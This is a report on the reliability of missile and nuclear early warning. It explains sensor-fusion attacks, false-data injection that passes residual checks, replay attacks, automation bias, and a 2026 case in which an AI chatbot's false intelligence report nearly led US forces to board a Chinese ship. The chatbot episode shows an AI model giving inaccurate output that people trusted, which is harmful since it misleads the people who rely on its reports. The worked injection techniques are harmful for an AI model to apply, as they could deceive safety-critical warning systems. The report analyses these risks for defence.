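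DOT&E's fiscal 2025 assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, ranks cyberattack among the five main challenges for American missile defense. In July 2025 testers examined the vulnerability of the early-warning radar at Fylingdales in England to attacks by insiders and "nearsiders", people who can get close to the equipment but aren't authorized to access its computers. Other teams tested a new long-range radar and the network that connects missile-defense sensors to weapons. DOT&E still doesn't have enough data to assess fully how the whole system would survive a cyberattack.

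Much less is public about nuclear command. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) mentions special assessments of nuclear command, control and communications, and warns of a widening gap in capability between the Pentagon's test attackers and hostile states. In June 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which covered nuclear command after an attack, but released none of the findings. The office began an audit of the nuclear command network's cybersecurity in January 2026, according to its *Project Announcement* (2026).

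### AI-found flaws and hurried patches

AI made software flaws much easier to find in 2026. In April Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched at the time of the report.

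AI models that can find software flaws help both attackers and defenders. Defenders have an advantage with secret military software because they can give a model the full source code, which an attacker usually can't. They have less of an advantage with the commercial software that many weapon systems also rely on.

A patch can help an attacker, since comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. AI can help turn that comparison into a working attack faster. Operators who spend months testing a patch before installing it therefore leave the system exposed to a flaw that others can now find quickly.

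Installing a patch without testing it is also risky, because a bad patch could cut off a warning network's data or change how software interprets it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. NORAD rushed out a software fix after a false warning on June 3, 1980, but the same false warning occurred again three days later.

Installing a patch everywhere on the same day could also make a common-cause failure more likely. Operators could patch the satellite system first and the radar system later, so that a bad update would affect only one, but the radar system would stay vulnerable for longer.

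Independent testing shrank as this problem grew. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a GAO finding that 90 of 173 programs left DOT&E's oversight list after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025. Some of the 90 had been canceled or merged, so the number overstates the loss of oversight. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that DOT&E also closed the directorate that covered space and missile defense but set up new cyber and space units. The net effect on warning systems is unclear.

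### How many lying sensors defeat the fusion center

A Byzantine sensor is one that an attacker controls and can use to send any report, including a plausible false one. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) calculates how many such sensors would make all the reports worthless.

Suppose each sensor correctly detects an attack with probability d and gives a false alarm with probability f. A fraction α of the sensors lie. A lying sensor turns a 0 (no alarm) into a 1 (alarm) with probability P₁₀, and a 1 into a 0 with probability P₀₁. The chance that the fusion center receives an alarm from any one sensor during an attack is

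(1 − α)d + α[(1 − P₀₁)d + P₁₀(1 − d)]

The first term covers honest sensors. The second covers lying sensors that either pass on a real alarm or invent one. In quiet times the formula is the same with f in place of d. Subtracting the quiet version from the attack version leaves

(d − f) × [1 − α(P₁₀ + P₀₁)]

An alarm is evidence of an attack only if this difference is above zero. It reaches zero when

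α = 1 / (P₁₀ + P₀₁)

Falsified reports can make alarms equally common in attacks and in quiet times, so that the alarms give no information about whether an attack is under way. This requires compromising at least half the sensors, and half is enough only if every compromised sensor reverses every report.

The reports lose most of their value well before that point. The table uses the sensor from the earlier examples and assumes that compromised sensors reverse every report.

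| Share of sensors that lie | Chance of an alarm in an attack | Chance of an alarm in quiet times | Likelihood ratio of one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 0.1% | 990 |
| 1% | 98% | 1.1% | 89 |
| 10% | 89% | 10% | 8.8 |
| 25% | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

A large network can still work with weak evidence. If 40 of 100 sensors were sending false reports, the center would receive about 60 alarms during an attack and 40 in quiet times, and that difference is usually enough to tell the two apart.

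An attacker who controls more than half the sensors can do more damage by reversing some of their reports than by reversing all of them. If the center knew that 80 percent of sensors always reversed their reports, it could treat each silence as an alarm and each alarm as a silence. Kailkhura and colleagues show that the attacker does best when α(P₁₀ + P₀₁) equals 1, where α is the share of sensors compromised and P₁₀ and P₀₁ are the probabilities that a compromised sensor reverses each of the two kinds of report. An attacker with 80 percent of the sensors who reverses both kinds equally often would therefore reverse 62.5 percent of those sensors' reports.

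An attacker who only hides alarms (P₁₀ = 0) would have to control every sensor to make the reports worthless. Any alarm that got through would still be strong evidence, because the compromised sensors send no fabricated alarms. But fewer alarms would get through, and a center that required several before declaring an attack could miss a real one.

### Why a few sensors are less safe

Kailkhura and colleagues make several assumptions, all of which could fail in a missile-warning system. They assume that all sensors are equally accurate, that their errors are independent and that the communication lines are perfect. They also assume that the fusion center is not compromised and that it has the fraction of sensors sending false reports, but not their identities. Finally, they assume that each compromised sensor falsifies its report using only its own measurement, without coordinating with the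 others.

When a warning system has only two kinds of sensor, an intruder who controls one can make a confirmed false alarm much more likely. An intruder who controls the radar, for example, can wait until the satellite gives a false alarm by accident and then make the radar confirm it. The two sensors would then falsely agree as often as the satellite gives a false alarm, which in the earlier example is once in a thousand quiet occasions rather than once in a million.

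Sensors also differ in accuracy, and an attacker would choose the most trusted one. Suppose one sensor is as good as those in the table, and four weaker ones each detect 70 percent of attacks and give false alarms 30 percent of the time. The intruder controls only the good sensor and makes it report a missile, while the other four stay silent. Unaware of the intrusion, a center using the Chair-Varshney rule would multiply the odds of attack by about 33, because the false report would outweigh the silence of the other four sensors.

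Shared software makes it more likely that an intruder can capture several sensors at once. If an intruder has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each of three sensors, the chance of capturing at least two is about 3 percent. If all three run the same software and one flaw opens them all, the chance is 10 percent, and the intruder could then make all three send the same false report.

### False data that pass a consistency check

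Engineers can check whether sensor readings fit together, but an intruder who understands the check can choose changes that pass it. In *The Internet of Things* (2018), Chen, Kar and Moura explain this problem, called false-data injection, using power grids. The measurements follow the equation

z = Hx + e

Here x is the true state, such as the positions of several missiles, and z is the list of sensor readings. The matrix H describes what each sensor should read for a given state, and e is random error. The computer finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those expected for that estimate. A large residual sets off an alarm.

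Suppose the intruder wants to shift the estimate by c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual has not changed, so the test gives the same result as before, however large c is.

For example, three sensors track two missiles along a line. The first measures one missile's position, the second the other's, and the third the distance between them. The true readings are 10, 30 and 20 kilometers. An intruder who wants the first missile to appear 5 kilometers farther along the line changes them to 15, 30 and 15. The readings are still consistent with each other, even though the intruder changed only the first and third.

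If the intruder could change only the first reading, the numbers would be 15, 30 and 20, and the check would reveal a conflict but not which sensor was false. Chen and colleagues give the general rule that the check can detect tampering with up to s sensors if, after any s sensors are removed, the rest still determine the whole state. In this example, s is one. In practice, random error in the readings can mask small changes.

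Keeping the measurement matrix H secret would not protect a missile-warning system much, because an intruder could largely work it out from where the sensors are and what they measure. Checking readings over time is stricter, since a false track must also follow the laws of motion, but an intruder could meet that requirement by calculating the path a real missile would take. The most useful check is therefore to compare the reports with a sensor reading that the intruder cannot alter.

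### How well software detects tampering

The most detailed public tests come from nuclear engineering. Argonne National Laboratory runs a test loop that pumps molten sodium through equipment like that of an advanced reactor, but without a nuclear core. In *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (2025), Blakely, Li and colleagues altered copies of the loop's recorded data in 12 ways and tested four methods of detecting the changes, running 243 experiments in all.

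They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen tampered reading a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means every tampered reading scores higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The last column of the table estimates how many attacks an operator would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate, which AUC does not show. The estimates assume that suspicion scores for clean and tampered readings follow bell curves of equal width.

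| Kind of tampering | Average AUC | Tampered readings caught if 5% of clean ones raise false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated changes at several sites | 0.739 | About 23% |
| Slow sensor drift with missing data | 0.684 | About 17% |
| Oscillating flow readings | 0.678 | About 16% |
| Reduced precision with added noise | 0.592 | About 9% |

At one reading every 30 seconds, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce 144 false alarms a day. The software has more chances to detect a long attack, but if the intruder's changes look normal in one reading, they will probably look normal in later ones too.

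The best method, which looks for sudden changes in a signal's statistics, had an average AUC of 0.785. But it sometimes scored below 0.5 when the attack reduced the precision of the readings, meaning it tended to rate clean data as more suspicious than tampered data. Rounding 23.47291 degrees to 23.5 removes small natural fluctuations, so the false signal looked unusually steady.

These results may understate what good detectors can do. The weakest version of each attack used only 1 percent of its full strength, although stronger attacks were mostly no easier to detect. The team also counted every reading in an altered data set as tampered, so readings the attack had not changed could count as misses. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same project, reports an AUC of 0.903 for changes that broke physical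 relationships between sensors, but an intruder using false-data injection would keep those relationships intact.

### Replayed data

In a replay attack, an intruder records real data and plays it back later. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, did this at an Iranian nuclear site, where operators saw recorded normal readings while the malware interfered with the equipment. Because the replayed readings are real, software that examines each signal alone may find nothing wrong. In the Argonne tests, detection of replay attacks had an AUC of 0.643, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing at random.

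Researchers at Purdue University did better on their small research reactor by checking whether signals agreed with one another. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025), Dahm, Theos and colleagues inserted recordings of a shutdown into data from a running reactor to make it appear to have stopped. They trained a model on normal operation to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead, and flagged times when the prediction was too far from the reported count.

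The software correctly classified 93 percent of all the seconds in the tampered data sets, clean and tampered, but it caught about 80 percent of the tampered ones. Most of those it missed were at the start, before the false signal differed from the true one. In normal operation, it wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of seconds, which is still about 29 seconds an hour.

Vasili, Dahm and colleagues (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, tested the opposite deception, in which old readings hid a real emergency shutdown. They replayed up to six of nine signals and reported at least 95 percent accuracy. They deliberately did not replay the other three signals, which showed whether the control rods were moving, so that the software could notice a conflict. Dahm and colleagues also left these signals unaltered in their own study, so neither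 study shows what would happen if an intruder replayed every signal.

The most worrying case for a warning system is an intruder who controls the fusion center's input. The intruder could replay every sensor's data from a quiet night, and all the signals would agree. One defense is to add a small random change to the system and check that the sensors respond to it. For instance, a radar could vary its pulses unpredictably so that an old echo would not match. An infrared satellite sends out no pulses, so it would need another method, such as a secure time stamp on each report. That would fail if the intruder could change the data before the satellite stamped them.

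### Hacked sirens and public alerts

The best-documented false warnings caused by intruders come from civil alert systems. In February 2013, intruders broke into the emergency-alert equipment of several American television stations and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Federal regulators then told broadcasters to change the equipment's default passwords.

Late on April 7, 2017, someone set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas, which sounded on and off for about an hour and a half. City officials said the attacker had imitated the radio signal that activates the sirens, without breaking into a computer. The city's emergency line received about 4,400 calls that night, which made it harder for people with real emergencies to get through.

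In June 2022, false rocket sirens sounded in Jerusalem and Eilat. Israel's National Cyber Directorate suspected a cyberattack on municipal loudspeakers, which were separate from the military's alert system. In October 2023, attackers used a flaw in a privately made Israeli alert app to send a false warning of a nuclear bomb, according to the security company Group-IB. Hamas was firing real rockets at the time, so people who could hear explosions had more reason to believe the warning.

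Like the Hawaii alert, these cases are weak evidence about military warning, but they show that a secure central system can fail to protect the public if someone can send a believable alert through a weaker channel.

Attackers can also stop alerts from being sent. In November 2025 a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED, a commercial service that many American towns and counties used to send emergency messages. The attackers also stole residents' contact details. The company had to rebuild from a backup made in March, so people who had signed up since then were missing from the restored contact list.

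## How an error spreads under time pressure

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report described its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the mistake just before the operation and called it off. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Nobody has reported any sign that an enemy tampered with the data.

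### From a chatbot's answer to aircraft in the air

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command Pacific and asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's account that the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence," so it was doing the work of a fusion center. The table traces the error from there, based on summaries of CNN's story in Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

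| Handover | What happened | Did a check work? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to analyst | The chatbot gave a false answer about the cargo | No. The analyst did not notice the error |
| Analyst to the wider military | The analyst used AI again to format the answer as a standard report, which then circulated | No. The format apparently made the report look like conventional analysis |
| Report to commanders | Commanders treated it as accurate and planned an interception | No. They began preparations before anyone traced the claim to its source |
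| Commanders to forces | A boarding team got ready and aircraft took off | Yes. Officials re-examined the report, found the chatbot's error and stopped the operation |

All of this comes from CNN's anonymous sources. In the passages that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check the report against the cargo.

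*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes a defense official who declined to discuss specific intelligence reports. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike, and to determine whether the military has kept other failures secret. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) notes that the senators' own material does not independently establish either failure.

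It is also unclear what made officials take a second look. If a routine review caught the error, the military's checks worked, although very late, but if one person just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI was short of people to write one. It had filled three of its 10 positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

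Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the error happened under direct human supervision. That is a fair objection to the idea that having a human in the loop is enough, although humans also stopped the operation.

A 1993 case suggests that a boarding would not necessarily have led to war. The United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. No chatbot was involved, so human analysts can make this kind of mistake too. In 2026, however, the accusation came in the middle of a war, and the military prepared to use force in response.

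Officials also had more time than missile-warning officers, who must state their confidence within three minutes. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles a day, so commanders can usually spend hours checking a report about it.

### How a guess becomes a fact

An intelligence conclusion usually rests on several uncertain judgments. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a manifest describes a certain machine part, 80 percent sure that the buyer is a front company, and 80 percent sure that the part is for weapons. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 percent. A reader who sees just the conclusion cannot tell how uncertain it is.

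Keeping a word like "probably" in the report helps less than it seems to, because people can take the same word to mean very different odds. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped produce it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

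Repetition can also make a weak report look confirmed. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Analysts had years to discover this, so the error can happen without time pressure, but time pressure leaves no time to trace the reports back to one person.

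Language models could make such repetition harder to recognize. If three headquarters each had a model summarize the report on the Chinese ship, a commander could receive four differently worded documents that all depended on one chatbot answer.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag certain events, students using it responded correctly to only 59 percent of them, compared with 97 percent for students who had no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted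 it.

The effect is smaller in medicine. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice from medical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. If doctors made 20 mistakes in 100 cases without the software, they would make about 25 when it gave them wrong advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest security study, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias leveled off among people who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make officers more confident in an AI system without teaching them when to doubt it.

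In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 future army officers at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares their results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a target, received advice and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone than the public to both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

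This is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence about officers in a crisis. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, and the typical participant finished the survey in 12 minutes, with nobody's life at stake. The public had also taken the test at least 22 months earlier, when fewer people had used chatbots, so some of the difference may be due to timing rather than military training.

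Other research suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the other nine had used paid online participants with little reason to check the answers.

Reliable machines can make people more likely to accept a wrong output. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators of a warning model that had been right for years would have good reason to stop checking it.

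Evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical image analysis, cites one experiment in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. Time pressure does reduce the number of checks a person can carry out, whether or not it changes their trust in the machine.

Chatbots may be especially persuasive because they explain their answers in fluent language. Defense One (2026) describes research from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School on "cognitive surrender," in which users relied on a language model even when they knew it was wrong. In one Wharton experiment with reasoning puzzles, users' accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. A Princeton study found that talking to a popular chatbot left people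 more confident but "no closer to the truth."

### Alarm fatigue

People respond less to alarms when many are false. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, about 90 percent of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If a quarter were real, they responded to about a quarter. Someone who treated missile warnings this way would ignore almost all of them, including a real one.

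Procedure requires warning officers to evaluate each alarm, but they may do so less carefully after many false ones. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. None of the threats was real, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking would have been right each time.

People can also disregard warnings about data quality, as commanders reportedly did when they overrode the flags on outdated records before the Minab strike. When a large share of records is flagged, the flags give little guidance about which ones are dangerously wrong.

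The same officer can have both alarm fatigue, which leads people to dismiss warnings, and automation bias, which leads people to accept them. After years of minor alerts and accurate high scores, the officer might dismiss low scores quickly and accept the next high one. A model that was confidently wrong would then get less scrutiny than one that was unsure.

### Links that remove pauses

When one person phones another about a warning, either may notice that it makes no sense. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command learned within minutes from a call to NORAD that there was no sign of a launch. The Pentagon wants its planned fusion engine to support fully automated workflows, which would not include such a conversation.

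AI can also reduce the number of people who see a report. Kahn and colleagues describe an American army unit that used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people. It performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Many of those 2,000 probably had no chance to catch a targeting error, but some did.

On May 6, 2010, automated selling helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. A safety mechanism at a futures exchange then stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The episode shows that automated systems can push one another further than any of their owners intended, and that even a very short pause may break the cycle. It does not show how long a military pause should be, because trading software reacts to prices, not to signs of attack.

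### Airliners and friendly aircraft mistaken for attackers

Air defense is the closest well-documented test of how people identify threats in minutes or seconds. The details below come mostly from official investigations.

| Case | What the crew thought it was | What went wrong | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Iranian fighter | The crew misread correct data on an Iranian airliner | 290 |
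| Patriot, March 2003 | Anti-radar missile | The computer misclassified a British jet | 2 |
| Patriot, April 2003 | Ballistic missile | The system produced a false missile track, and the battery shot down an American jet | 1 |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Cruise missile | A misaligned launcher showed a Ukrainian airliner in the wrong direction | 176 |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship missile | The crew misidentified an American jet returning to its carrier | 0 |

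The American cruiser Vincennes fired on Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after the plane took off. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a descending F-14. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew knew that an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark a year earlier. The Navy's investigators concluded that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

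A data-fusion error may have contributed. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers. The system kept one and reassigned the other to a distant American aircraft. According to one later explanation, a crew member asked about the old number and got the altitude of the American aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner's.

Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. This account goes further than the Navy's findings. Aegis had the right altitude and code, but the crew had to decide what the aircraft was.

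The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by accepting the machine's errors. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of relying on automated settings. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and its own communications equipment had not yet arrived. In the second case, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, commanders ordered the launchers to be ready in case the reported missile was real. The report was false, but the battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready caused it to fire.

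Iran shot down Flight PS752 in January 2020, hours after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq and while expecting a counterattack. According to Iran's investigation, soldiers had moved the launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees and an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching the city. The operator could not reach the command center and fired without approval. An Iranian general said he had 10 seconds to decide. Victims' families and the Canadian government have criticized Iran's account as incomplete, and outsiders cannot check much of it.

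These cases can't be used to estimate how often nuclear warning would fail. An air-defense crew can often fire on its own authority, but only the president can order an American nuclear launch. The cases also come from a huge number of encounters. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 war, so Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many encounters, even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once.

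### Multiplying the checks

A simple calculation shows how much haste could matter. Suppose a warning system records 100 ambiguous events a year, and each must pass three independent checks before a leader hears that an attack is under way. If each check wrongly passes one false warning in 100, the expected number that reach the leader each year is

100 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one every 10,000 years. If haste makes each check pass one in 10, the result is 0.1 a year, or one every 10 years. Each check has become 10 times worse, and the system as a whole 1,000 times worse.

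| Assumption | False warnings that reach a leader |
|---|---|
| Careful checks all year | One every 10,000 years |
| Hasty checks all year | One every 10 years |
| Hasty checks for one week a year | About one every 500 years |
| Careful first check, but each later check passes half of what reaches it | One every 4 years |

In the third case, 95 percent of the risk falls in the one hasty week. If that week also brought 10 times as many ambiguous events, a false warning would reach a leader about once every 50 years. An average over calm years would therefore be a poor measure of the danger in a crisis.

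The last case is the worst, even though no one is rushed. Its reviewers mostly trust the person before them, as the commanders did with the report on the Chinese ship. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would only halve the risk, while an independent one who let through one false warning in 100 would cut it to a hundredth.

These numbers are only illustrative, but American records give a rough idea of one of them. Of the 147 conferences about possible threats, four, or about one in 37, led to a threat assessment conference. None of those four led to a missile attack conference. Four cases are too few to tell how reliable that last check was, because even a check that failed half the time would stop all four about 6 percent of the time.

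Published models of accidental nuclear war multiply probabilities in a similar way. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from a disaster to the events that would have to combine to cause it. In their model, war starts only if a serious false alarm occurs and leaders mistake it for an attack, a mistake that may be more likely in a crisis. They estimated the annual chance of such a war between the United States and Russia at a few hundredths of a percent to several percent.

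Martin Hellman's 2008 model covers crises like the one over Cuba in 1962, whether or not a false alarm is involved. He estimated a 6 percent annual chance of an event that could start such a crisis, and a one-in-three chance that the event would start one. He then allowed a 10 to 50 percent chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for escalation to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives an annual chance of full-scale war between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. The 25-fold range comes from the last two probabilities, for which there is almost no data.

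Even in a crisis, a false warning that reaches a leader leads to war only if the leader believes it and chooses to fire. The models are therefore better for comparing the effects of different changes than for predicting when a war might happen.

### When one side's precautions alarm the other

A country that receives a false warning may start its bombers' engines, disperse its missiles or send up command aircraft. These steps make its forces harder to destroy but also look like preparations for an attack. The other country may then take the same precautions, which the first country's sensors will detect.

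The first country can easily mistake this reaction for confirmation. Suppose the chance of attack is one in 10,000, and an alarm from the sensor in the earlier examples raises it to 9 percent. The enemy's missile units then leave their bases, which they do before 90 percent of attacks but in only 1 percent of quiet weeks. An analyst who uses those figures will multiply the odds by 90 and put the chance at 90 percent.

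But the first country has just put its own forces on alert. If the enemy would respond to that by dispersing its missiles 80 percent of the time even when it plans no attack, the dispersal is barely more likely before an attack than without one, and the correct chance of an attack is about 10 percent. The two sensors may work on different physical principles, and the second may be entirely accurate, but the first false alarm caused both pieces of evidence. A model trained on peacetime data would make the same mistake unless its developers included the effect of their own side's actions.

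Whether the cycle dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each responds to a one-step rise in the other's alert level by raising its own by g steps, where g is less than 1. A false alarm that first raises one side by a single step will eventually raise it by

1 / (1 − g²)

steps. If g is 0.5, the total is only 1.3 steps. If g is 0.9, it is more than five, and if g reaches 1, nothing in the formula stops the escalation. Real governments can talk to each other or decide to stop, which this formula leaves out. Faster automated responses would leave them less time to do either.

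One officer may have interrupted such a cycle in November 1983. NATO was holding Able Archer, an exercise that practiced the release of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity but advised against raising the American alert level. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed," because Perroots did not know how worried the Soviet side might be. No one can know what a higher American alert would have led to.

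### Wars provoked by third parties

A third party could start this cycle on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) revives the Cold War term "catalytic nuclear war", which means a nuclear war between two countries that a third party provokes. Cold War strategists feared that a small nuclear power might draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a war and escape unharmed, but this never happened.

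Johnson argues that AI makes it more plausible that an attacker, even one without nuclear weapons, could provoke a nuclear war between other states. AI could help a weaker attacker break into early-warning satellites and radars, which would otherwise take more skill and money than most groups have. It also makes it easier to flood leaders with false information during a crisis, when overload and unfamiliar technology push people toward quick, intuitive judgments.

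His main example dates from 2016, when a fake news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defense ministry then said the story was false. The case shows that a crude fake can reach a senior official, but it is weak evidence that one could cause a war, since there is no public sign that Pakistan moved any forces.

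The incident with the Chinese ship supports Johnson's argument better in one respect, even though no third party was involved, because military aircraft took off in response to a false claim about nuclear weapons. Someone who wanted that result could have tried to plant false shipping records where an American analyst's chatbot would find them. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported a similar concern from an American special operations leader a month before CNN's story appeared.

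There are also good reasons to doubt such a plot would succeed. The third party would have to stay hidden from two governments with strong reasons to find it, and could suffer terribly from the war it started. It could not easily control how either government reacted. To fake a missile attack, it would also have to cause false readings from both satellites and radars. The more realistic danger is probably a smaller deception during an existing crisis, such as a false report that leads one side to board a ship or raise its alert level.

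### The record of people stopping false warnings

The most reassuring evidence is that people have stopped every known false warning of nuclear attack. Officers did so in November 1979 and twice in June 1980, as did Stanislav Petrov in 1983. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Officers tracked the rocket for several minutes and saw that it was not heading for Russia.

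This record deserves weight because the people involved knew how serious a mistake would be, and most looked for reasons to doubt the warning. Officers also resolved thousands of routine conferences without trouble. A skeptic could fairly say that calculations like those above treat people as unreliable checks, when in practice people become more careful as the stakes rise.

But five serious cases are not many. Even if people failed to stop 45 percent of such warnings, they would have a 5 percent chance of stopping five in a row. The record is also biased, because if one of the five had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Air defense does not have that bias, because investigators can examine its failures. People under pressure there have shot down airliners and their own side's aircraft.

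The successes also depended on circumstances that may not last. In 1979 and 1980 officers could compare the warning with direct sensor data, and in 1995 Russian officers had time to track the rocket. Petrov distrusted a new system, but an officer in his position today might have only a fused score from software that had been accurate for years.

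## Safeguards, and whether AI makes warning more reliable

Software that shows officers a single fused score could weaken the human checks that have stopped false warnings. But AI could also strengthen them by removing clutter that officers now sort through by hand. The evidence for this is fairly good on one narrow task but thin on the others.

### Filtering false missile tracks

Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders (2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). Anita McCorvey, who led the upkeep of the infrared warning satellites, proposed using machine learning to filter out the false alarms. The algorithms assess dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a study of more than 100,000 real and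 false tracks, the algorithms removed 80 percent of the false tracks without discarding a real event.

Reim wrote in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software would begin operational use at the satellites' ground stations in 2025. Both accounts describe plans, so the 80 percent figure comes from the study, not from live service.

At that rate, operators would receive about 43 tracks a day instead of 217, but only about one in 240 of those remaining would be real. The filter passes every real track and one false track in five, so passing it raises the odds that a track is real only fivefold (a likelihood ratio of 5). The filter therefore saves a lot of work and may reduce alarm fatigue, but it does little to confirm that any particular missile exists.

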